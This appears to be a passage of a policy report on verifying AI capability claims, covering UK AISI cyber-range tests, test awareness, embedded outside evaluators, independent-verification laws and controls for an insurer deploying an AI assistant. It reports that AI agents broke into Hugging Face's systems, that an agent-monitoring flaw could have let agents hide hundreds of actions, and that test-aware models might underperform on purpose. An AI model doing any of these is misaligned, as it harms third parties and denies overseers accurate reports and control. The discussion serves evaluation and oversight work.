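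GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical problem stopped a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

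Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-defended company. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice an intruder, and AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today.

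Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI treats the results as a minimum because it thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve them.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

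OpenAI had already rated Astra as Critical before AISI published its results. According to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, from the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, the models' behaviour in the test supports that rating for both. Their behaviour fits the second part of OpenAI's definition fairly well, since they were given a general goal and devised new methods to attack a hardened target. However, the models started inside the network, so they did not carry out the attack from start to finish, and Zero Energy is only one simulated target. The test provides little evidence on the other part of the definition, which requires working exploits in many real critical systems.

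Those gaps don't matter much for a decision about safeguards. OpenAI would need to rule out the Critical level to justify weaker protection, and that would be very hard for a model that solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts.

### How quickly findings of failure expire

AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Its earlier findings had not lasted long either. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended systems.

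That spring, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point, no model had completed Cooling Tower, a test range that simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, with the same name, later completed it in three of ten attempts.

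AISI's estimates of the trend had the same problem. In November 2025 it calculated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models soon beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

A claim that a model lacks a capability needs an expiry date. The developer should also set its alert thresholds lower than the past trend suggests. If a model can complete half the steps of an attack in a test, the developer should prepare for the next version to complete all of them.

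The finding also has to account for who can get the model. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are four to six months behind the leading models in cyber ability. Haigh therefore expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Even if a company restricts access to its own model, a claim that attackers in general lack the ability will not stay true for long.

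### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators usually assume that a model performs as well as it can in a capability test. That assumption is weaker if the model can detect the test, because it may then behave as it predicts the evaluator wants. It could also underperform if it predicts that a good score would lead to restrictions.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six OpenAI models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared a safety test, which measured whether models respected warnings, with similar situations from anonymised records of real use. The share of cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated ranged from 57.0% to 83.7% in the test and from 4.6% to 23.5% in real use, depending on the model.

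These models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they know they are being tested. The researchers attribute this to the models guessing, often wrongly, what the test was measuring. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

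The study shows that evaluators cannot correct for test recognition by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the effect depends on what the model believes. A model's writing is an imperfect guide to that belief, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and some models mentioned a test in more than a fifth of the real cases. The study measured behaviour, so it does not show that models hide dangerous abilities, and its test cases and real cases were only roughly comparable.

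OpenAI finds that each generation of models is better than the last at detecting artificial data and inconsistent responses from simulated tools, so a test that was realistic enough for one model may not be for the next.

A model's awareness that it is being tested does little to weaken evidence that it can do something. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took over a simulated network whether or not it knew that the network was a simulation. Test awareness weakens a claim of inability much more, because a model that deliberately underperformed would produce the same results that the developer reports as reassuring. The developer should at least publish how often the model mentioned being tested and whether its scores differed in those runs. If the model mentioned the test in most runs, the developer needs other evidence before relaxing any safeguards.

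## Who should check the evidence?

A developer that reports how often its model mentioned being tested has also chosen the test, when to stop and what to publish, and it stands to lose money if the results are bad. The insurer faces a smaller version of this problem because its vendor wrote the 1,000 questions, marked the answers and now advertises the score. Someone with less to gain from a good result could check the evidence, but such people usually know less about the system.

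### What each checker can offer

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four things Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator needs: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. These criteria are also a fair way to compare other checkers, including a company's own staff.

The team that built a system can see all of it and knows where it is fragile. But it also made the assumptions that need checking. If the engineers assumed that customers would name their policy type, the test questions they wrote probably include it too. A separate internal team might notice this, and NIST's MEASURE 1.3 allows such a team. The team's findings will carry more weight if its manager can delay a release and doesn't report to the head of product. Outsiders can also check the internal team's work. For example, when METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it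 saw a draft of the company's internal review.

A paid outside firm can hire staff quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Few nonprofits could match that spending, but a nonprofit has no shareholders who want it to keep the client.

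The insurer, as the buyer, also checks the evidence. It knows its customers and loses money if the assistant is bad, but it can't see how the vendor built the product or what data the model was trained on.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Competence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that built the system | Complete | None | Knows the system best, but shares its own blind spots | Only what the company approves |
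| A separate internal team | Nearly complete | Partial, since it has the same employer | Good, if the company staffs it well | Only what the company approves |
| A paid outside firm | What the contract allows | Weak if it needs the client's next contract | Varies | What the contract allows |
| A nonprofit evaluator | From a few models to employee-like access | No profit motive, but needs the developer's goodwill | Strong in a few specialities | From a brief summary to full reports with redactions |
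| A government institute | Unreleased models, often without safeguards | No commercial stake, but politicians set its priorities | Strong on security, with access to secret intelligence | Its government decides |
| The buyer | The finished product, if the contract permits tests | Strong until its managers have defended the purchase | Knows the use but seldom the model | What the contract allows |

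### Testing by governments

US government testing of AI models before release began with voluntary agreements, the first of which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that US and UK testers jointly examined Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet later that year and published their findings. The model completed 36% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and testers got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

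On 5 May 2026 CAISI, as NIST's testing centre was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so its testers can measure what a model can do and not just what it refuses to do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can use intelligence about real attackers that no private evaluator would see.

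The number of evaluations shows that CAISI has had plenty of access, but outsiders can't tell from it what the tests found or whether the methods were good. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* describes a similar problem at the White House, which has asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release but doesn't plan to publish the details of its framework for assessing their cybersecurity risks. The columnist compares critics' objections to the case against secret safety tests for cars, though he suspects the government doesn't yet have much of a method to withhold.

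Governments have good reason to keep test questions secret, because models could learn the answers and attackers could learn from the tasks. It is harder to justify hiding how testers chose the tasks, how hard the testers tried and what would have counted as a failure. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that its Zero Energy test had a configuration error and lacked defenders, which made the result more useful without helping attackers much.

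### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. That month they also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had started work at the company. They have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR may also work for its competitors, but that Anthropic may share some details if the stakes justify it. METR colleagues on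 other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction provided it doesn't reveal the redacted content. This right is useful because readers who can't see a passage can still learn what an outsider thinks of the decision to remove it. In an earlier review, METR (2026) commented on all five of Anthropic's redactions. It thought that publishing the passages would have had some downside for the company without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, and it noted that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.

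NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with only METR in the highest. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Someone who reads that "independent evaluators" reviewed a model should therefore ask which tier they were in.

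Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But banks can't choose their examiners or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR and isn't legally required to let METR stay.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would give it away.
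- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
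- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Apollo mostly claims that something is absent, so its report will need to show how likely its methods were to find subversion if it existed. Goodfire's work sounds useful but is closer to consulting than to checking. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi compares it to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

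Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in one of those models, it could tell the committee but not the public.

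Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for "responsible disclosure periods", under which the company can ask an assessor to delay publication. A month's delay is reasonable if a report describes a security flaw that OpenAI hasn't fixed, but a delay without a deadline would in effect let OpenAI block publication.

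### Does embedding weaken independence?

Critics say that OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of the September promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might well deter an engineer worried about a hidden fault from contacting Apollo.

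OpenAI replies that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also has a real security problem, since an evaluator who moves between rival companies could carry valuable secrets. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say on so much of what assessors examine.

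Earlier work at OpenAI supports both sides. Over three weeks in July and August 2026, two researchers from safety nonprofits, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They had access to internal code and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. They probably couldn't have done this from outside. But CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary, and that the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

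METR and Redwood also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI first planned to give the investigators two days on site but eventually gave them six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

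Embedded evaluators are under pressure to be lenient, so a finding that embarrasses the developer is probably sound, while a reassuring one needs more support. Embedding makes serious faults easier to find, so it seems better than testing from outside, provided that evaluators can disclose every refusal and redaction. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a report found no serious faults because the system has none or because the evaluators' search was restricted.

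### Competence, and a method that works

An independent checker with full access can still be wrong. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a credible checker has to show both that its staff can apply a method properly and that the method can support the conclusion.

Other fields have ways of checking both the tester's competence and the test's validity. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, a laboratory has to show that it can carry out a standard method correctly. If it has changed the method or invented its own, it also has to validate that method. Accreditation covers particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water can't claim accreditation for its tests of fire doors. AI evaluators design many of their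 own tests, and under this standard they would have to validate them.

Proficiency testing checks whether laboratories get the right answers. An organiser sends several laboratories the same sample and compares their results, and ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers. For AI, an organiser could plant 20 faults in an insurance assistant and see how many each evaluator finds. The auditing games described earlier, in which one team hides a model's abilities from another, work similarly. Evaluators, like models, may try harder when they know they are being tested. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding test cases in evaluators' routine work where possible.

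Proficiency tests don't always expose a bad method. Suppose ten firms all use the lenient AI grader from the earlier example and report 95% for an assistant that is right 90% of the time. If the organiser treats the most common result as correct, as some schemes do, every firm passes.

Forensic science had this problem. Dentists testified for decades that they could match bite marks to a suspect's teeth, and many had the right credentials. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the US president concluded that bite-mark analysis did not meet scientific standards for validity. Better training would not have helped, because the method lacked support. Scientific foundation reviews are meant to catch unsupported methods. Reviewers gather the studies of a method and ask what it can establish, how often it is wrong and under what conditions. A foundation review of AI graders might compare their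 grades with experts' grades in insurance, medicine and law, and find that the graders work in one field but not in another.

Kalkar and colleagues report that AI evaluation has no accepted criteria for certifying evaluators and no institutions for establishing that methods work. They propose that authorities start by checking what they can about evaluators, such as their expertise, record-keeping and conflicts of interest, and require validated methods as these become available. Until then, evaluators should disclose when no validated method exists for a question. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information.

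For now, an official licence for AI evaluators would therefore show much more about the people than about their tests. The insurer can ask a testing firm directly for evidence about both. The firm should be able to name faults it has found in products similar to the assistant and show that its test catches deliberately planted faults.

### Which laws require a check?

Several US states have passed laws on independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that a public authority recognises as competent to check AI systems against set criteria. Most of these laws do not require anyone to use an IVO. The table follows Kalkar and colleagues' account of the situation in October 2026.

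| Law or proposal | Status | What it does | Does it require a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets a state agency designate IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits on catastrophic risk from 2028 | Yes |
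| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs that assess AI systems against state standards | No |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Outlines audits of frontier models twice a year by IVOs that CAISI would license | Yes, if enacted in that form |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Requires very large developers to undergo assessment every six months by IVOs that the Commerce Department would license | Yes, if enacted |

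Illinois requires an audit by people who are "competent" and "financially independent" of the developer, but doesn't name an authority to decide who qualifies. California will have a list of qualified organisations, though no company has to hire one. If an Illinois developer chose an auditor from California's list, outsiders would at least know that a state agency had looked at the auditor's methods.

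In Connecticut's pilot, a company that volunteers for verification and passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This may attract more companies than an appeal to good practice would. It also gives them a reason to look for a lenient examiner, so the pilot's success will depend on how strictly the state selects and supervises the five examining organisations.

The federal draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, and would override some state laws on AI. Protection from lawsuits might make evaluators more willing to publish unfavourable findings. But it would remove one penalty for careless work, so the licensing authority would have to check that work more closely.

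None of this helps the insurer much, because the Illinois law and both federal proposals concern catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models, not wrong answers about flood cover. Kalkar and colleagues think this focus is a mistake and want IVOs to examine products where people use them. They work in AI evaluation and would benefit from a larger market for it, but their argument fits the evidence that testing a bare model gives little information about a product built on it. They also don't think every product needs an outside check. The same model might need one for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

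An outside check of a product also needs information from the company that made it. When Michigan's state auditor examined an unemployment benefits system, the agency relied on an outside developer for the data and could not supply complete and timely records. An insurer could have the same problem if its contract doesn't require the vendor to cooperate.

### Who chooses and pays the checker?

A company that chooses and pays its own checker can hire a different one after a bad report. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to judge how safe their securities were. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings. When the housing market collapsed, the agencies sharply downgraded the securities.

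Shopping around for a checker distorts results even if every checker is honest, because a poor product may pass one of several firms' tests by luck, just as it may when a vendor keeps repeating its own test. Publicly registering each test before it starts would be a cheap way to largely solve this part of the problem.

The pressure to please a paying client is harder to remove. Anthropic's own conditions include financial independence, yet it will pay Accenture to evaluate it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture could survive losing one client, but after investing $1 billion in this business, it would have a strong reason to keep its first client.

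Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund. Developers, and eventually companies that use AI, would pay fees in advance according to their size and the complexity of the work. A separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. Neither the evaluators nor the companies would have a say in running the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they check, just as US financial auditors already cannot sell some services to the companies they audit.

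Parts of this scheme exist elsewhere. US public companies pay compulsory fees to fund the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products. Britain's financial regulator can order a firm to pay for an independent review. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. This arrangement keeps the company at a distance from individual cases, but the board still relies on Meta for more money.

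A compulsory fund has its own drawbacks. It needs a law, an administrator, and an auditor to check the administrator. An assigned evaluator may need weeks to learn a system that the developer's usual evaluator already knows, and the model may be out of date by then. Fees also take a larger share of revenue from small companies. A $100,000 evaluation is trivial for a leading developer but would take a fifth of the revenue of a vendor that earns $500,000. A sliding scale would shift that cost to larger companies, which would then want more influence over how the fund spends their money.

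Independence rules also reduce the number of eligible evaluators. Few people can test the most advanced models well, and many of them have worked for the developers or have friends who do. Banning everyone with such ties would leave too few, so it makes more sense to exclude people with a direct financial interest and require the others to disclose their ties.

Such a fund seems worth its costs for the few developers whose mistakes could harm people who never dealt with them. Buyers of ordinary products could do something similar without a new law. If 20 insurers each contributed $15,000 a year, they would have $300,000 to test the assistants that vendors offer them. They would need the vendors' permission, and insurers that paid nothing might learn the results anyway. But the evaluator would depend on the contributing insurers for its next contract, and they lose money when a test misses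 a fault.

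## How does a requirement become controls on a product and duties in an organisation?

An evaluator's report makes no difference unless someone at the insurer has to read it and act on it. NIST's line on capability claims doesn't specify who evaluates a claim, when they do it, or what happens if the claim is false, so the insurer has to decide.

### From a clause to a decision

The path from a framework to a working control has seven steps. The insurer might fill them in like this:

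1. Framework clause: Evaluate claims about what a model can do (MS-2.3-002).
2. Control objective, the result the insurer wants: "No AI product answers our customers until we have checked the seller's accuracy claims."
3. Control: "Before approval, the testing team runs the product on a random sample of our customers' messages, and two claims handlers mark the answers."
4. Owner: "The head of customer service makes sure this happens."
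5. Evidence: "The team files the questions, answers, marks and product version with a signed report."
6. Decision: "The chief risk officer approves, restricts or rejects the product."
7. Trigger for review: "The approval ends after six months, or earlier if the vendor changes the model."

A vague control can satisfy every step on paper. *Control 2.5*, an open-source template for AI agents at financial firms, includes a release gate that requires a test pass rate above 95% and sign-off by users. A firm that copied only the pass rate could meet it with easy test questions, so the control must also specify where the questions come from.

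Srivastava proposes keeping the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision in separate records. Suppose the assistant answers 192 of 200 questions correctly, but the vendor chose the questions. The test result is 96%, but it's still unclear how the assistant will do with the insurer's customers. Srivastava would call the claim "unresolved", as distinct from "supported" or "refuted". The risk officer can restrict the product, ask the vendor to fix it, refer the decision upwards or stop the project, but shouldn't approve the product as if it had passed.

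He also wants the approver to be independent when a wrong answer could do serious harm. The approver should not be the manager who ran the test or the manager whose department wants the product. In the insurer's case, the head of customer service can own the control but shouldn't sign the approval.

The last step is the easiest to forget, because people have moved on to other work by the time it matters. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lists three sources of new risk after the first assessment: model updates, changes in data and changes in how people use a system. Each can be a trigger, provided someone is required to report it to the control's owner.

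### Controls on the model, the product and the process

Suppose the assistant tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage, because it looked up last year's policy document. The model summarised the document correctly, so a better model would have given the same wrong answer. The vendor could prevent the mistake with a product control that limits the assistant's search to current documents. But that works only if someone at the insurer marks old documents as expired, which is a control on a process.

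The developer usually operates the controls on a model, which include training it to refuse harmful requests and giving each version a fixed number. Controls on a product include filters, limits on what the assistant can do, and checks on its answers.

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, give the example of a product that checks each statement in an answer against reference documents. If the documents support three of four statements, the answer scores 0.75, and a product with a threshold of 0.85 sends it to a person for review. Raising the threshold catches more errors but creates more work for staff. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore treat the choice of threshold as a question of accountability as well as a technical one. A vendor that promised to reduce the insurer's calls by 60% would have a reason to set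 the threshold low, so the insurer should approve it.

Controls on processes cover what people have to do. The insurer needs at least four kinds:

- Purchasing: The buyer signs a contract only if it includes the right to test, results for each question and notice of model changes.
- Release approval: Nobody switches the assistant on for customers without a signed approval for that version and those topics.
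- Change management: Anyone who changes the documents, the instructions or the model records the change, and the owner decides what to retest.
- Incident handling: Staff report wrong answers to a named person who can switch off a topic, contact the customers affected and find the cause.

One product needs controls at all three levels because each leaves gaps that the others have to fill. A well-trained model can still read the wrong document. A vendor's update can remove a filter unnoticed if nobody is responsible for checking. A procedure can't stop the product from giving a wrong answer overnight, when the staff who follow it are off duty.

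The controls also need evidence. Srivastava distinguishes a control that merely exists from one whose design has been reviewed, one whose effect has been measured, and one whose measurements have been independently verified. Many companies rely on human review, for example, without knowing how well it works. The insurer could test its reviewers by slipping 20 wrong answers into a normal day's queue and counting how many they catch. If they catch only eight, the insurer should not tell its board that staff check every answer.

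### The finance industry's version of the framework

Financial companies don't have to write all of this from scratch. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* reports that the US Treasury released a voluntary framework of the same name on 19 February 2026. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, developed it with more than 100 financial organisations, including insurers. The framework is also meant for financial companies' suppliers, such as the insurer's vendor.

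The framework keeps NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and adds a more detailed level below them. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the international Financial Stability Board, describes this "fourth tier" as control objectives with sample controls and clear expectations about evidence.

A company begins by answering a questionnaire about its use of AI. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) lists six topics: business impact, governance, how the company deploys AI, its use of other companies' AI, its goals, and how sensitive and critical its data are. The answers place the company in one of four stages. KPMG contributed to the framework and sells advice on using it.

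| Stage | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|
| Initial | AI plays no part in critical functions or business decisions |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks only; AI does not deal with customers or sensitive data |
| Evolving | AI influences some outcomes but not critical business decisions |
| Embedded | AI makes autonomous decisions in critical functions, using sensitive data or the company's own models |

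At the Initial stage, 21 control objectives apply. The number rises with each stage until all 230 apply at the Embedded stage: 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage.

With stages, a small company can avoid controls it doesn't need, but the stages describe the company rather than the product. An insurer that has used AI only to summarise internal memos would leave the Minimal stage, probably for Evolving, as soon as its assistant began answering customers. More objectives would then apply, including some with little connection to the assistant. A company also assesses its own stage, which gives it a reason to choose a low one.

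The objectives use NIST's numbering, so GV-1.1.1 belongs to GOVERN 1.1 and concerns building laws, regulations and contracts into the company's AI policies. Objectives on performance in realistic conditions therefore sit under MEASURE 2.3, and those on validity and reliability under MEASURE 2.5. A subcategory usually has three to five objectives. A reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of "effective evidence" for each objective, so these two subcategories would normally come with 30 to 50 sample controls and 24 to 40 examples of evidence, which is far more help than NIST's own text offers.

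To meet MEASURE 2.3, the insurer could file a test report on a random sample of customers' messages, noting how the test differed from normal use. For MEASURE 2.5, it could add the comparison between its grader and its claims handlers, and a list of the topics, languages and customers that the test left out. KPMG warns that the framework's examples are illustrative and that following them doesn't guarantee that a company meets its regulator's requirements.

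Some controls on purchasing are less specific about accuracy. A law firm's summary, published by the legal publisher Mondaq, covers ten of the 230 controls. Under GOVERN 6.1.1, a company sets criteria for selecting other companies' AI that cover security, privacy, due diligence and contracts. Under MANAGE 3.1.5, it monitors the risks of those products and whether suppliers keep to their contracts. "Due diligence" can include testing the vendor's 95% claim, but a purchasing department could also take it to mean checking the vendor's finances. The insurer should explicitly link its purchasing control to the test under MEASURE 2.3.

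The Cyber Risk Institute argues that generative AI requires a shift from fixed software testing to continuous monitoring, because the same input can produce different outputs. It recommends consistency checks and expert spot-checks. This is good advice for an assistant already in use, but monitoring is a poor substitute for testing before launch, because any mistakes it found would already have affected the first customers.

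The framework is already slightly out of date. KPMG lists the bank guidance SR 11-7 among its sources, but US bank supervisors replaced that guidance two months after the framework came out. The new guidance excludes generative AI, so a bank with a customer service assistant may find the voluntary framework more useful. Lowenstein Sandler expects state regulators to look to the framework for emerging good practice, which matters to the insurer because US states regulate insurance.

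### Who can obtain which evidence

The developer, the vendor and the insurer can each obtain evidence that the others can't.

| Company | What it controls | Evidence it can obtain | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, the model's safeguards, the release and retirement of versions | Benchmark results, tests for dangerous capabilities, searches for test questions in the training data | The vendor's instructions, customers' questions, complaints |
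| Product builder (the vendor) | Instructions, document search, tools, filters | Tests of the whole product, records of each version, faults that other clients reported | The training data, what customers did after reading an answer |
| Deployer (the insurer) | Approved topics, policy documents, staff review | Tests on its own customers' messages, pilots, complaints, disputed claims | The training data, and the vendor's instructions unless the contract grants access |

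Each company should answer for the part it controls and pass on the evidence that the next one needs. NIST suggests in its Playbook that organisations measure whether designers, developers and deployers keep clear lines of responsibility. The insurer could check this by picking one wrong answer and asking who could have prevented it, who should have noticed it, and who has to fix it. If the vendor and the insurer name each other, the contract should be revised to make their responsibilities clearer.

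The insurer usually has no contract with the developer, so it depends on the vendor to obtain evidence and warnings. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* tell developers to use assessors who are independent of the development team, keep detailed records and share the findings with relevant stakeholders, such as senior managers and compliance teams. A vendor that wants those findings should therefore ask for them in its contract with the developer, and the insurer should ask to see that clause.

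The frameworks' names for roles can cause confusion. Chaturvedi and colleagues use "provider" for the company that supplies the model and "integrator" for the one that builds a product on it. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the provider would be the vendor. A control such as "The provider tests the system before release" could refer to the developer in one document and the vendor in another. The insurer can avoid this by naming companies in its controls.

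### Crosswalks between frameworks

A company that follows several frameworks will want to use the same evidence for all of them. Crosswalks, which match the requirements of one framework to those of another, are supposed to make this easier. Many crosswalks record only that two requirements are related. For instance, NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 lists ISO's guidance on verification and validation beside GOVERN 4.3, which covers testing, finding incidents and sharing information. The match doesn't show how much of GOVERN 4.3 the ISO guidance covers.

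Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, set out NIST's method for doing better. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy, but other fields can use it. Besides the simple crosswalk, they describe three styles:

- A supportive mapping shows how one item helps to achieve another. It might be a prerequisite, an essential part or just one way of doing it.
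- A structural mapping shows a hierarchy, such as which subcategories belong to a category.
- A set theory mapping shows how far two items overlap. One can be a subset or superset of the other, they can be equal, they can intersect, or they can have no relationship.

Set theory mappings also include a reason for each match, which may be that the two items are similar in wording, in meaning, or in the results of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues recommend this style for similar kinds of documents, such as two versions of a standard. They also want mappers to record who will use a mapping and why. Without that information, users have to guess what a match means and still need to read both documents.

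The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) applies the method to the Generative AI Profile. It compares NIST's suggested actions with a large catalogue of security and compliance controls, and rates the strength of each match on a scale up to 10. It describes its matches as functional, so the results of carrying out the two items should be similar. Several matches don't fit that description well:

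- NIST suggests considering models' "baseline" benchmark performance when choosing one to build on (MS-2.3-001). The matching control is about secure baseline configurations, which are security settings for computer systems. A company could configure its servers perfectly without learning which model is better.
- NIST suggests minimum performance thresholds for approving an AI system (GV-1.3-002). The matching controls measure the performance of the company's security and compliance programme.
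- MEASURE 2.3 calls for demonstrating performance in realistic conditions. The matching control calls for documentation that includes the system's capabilities and limitations. A vendor could document a figure that nobody had demonstrated.

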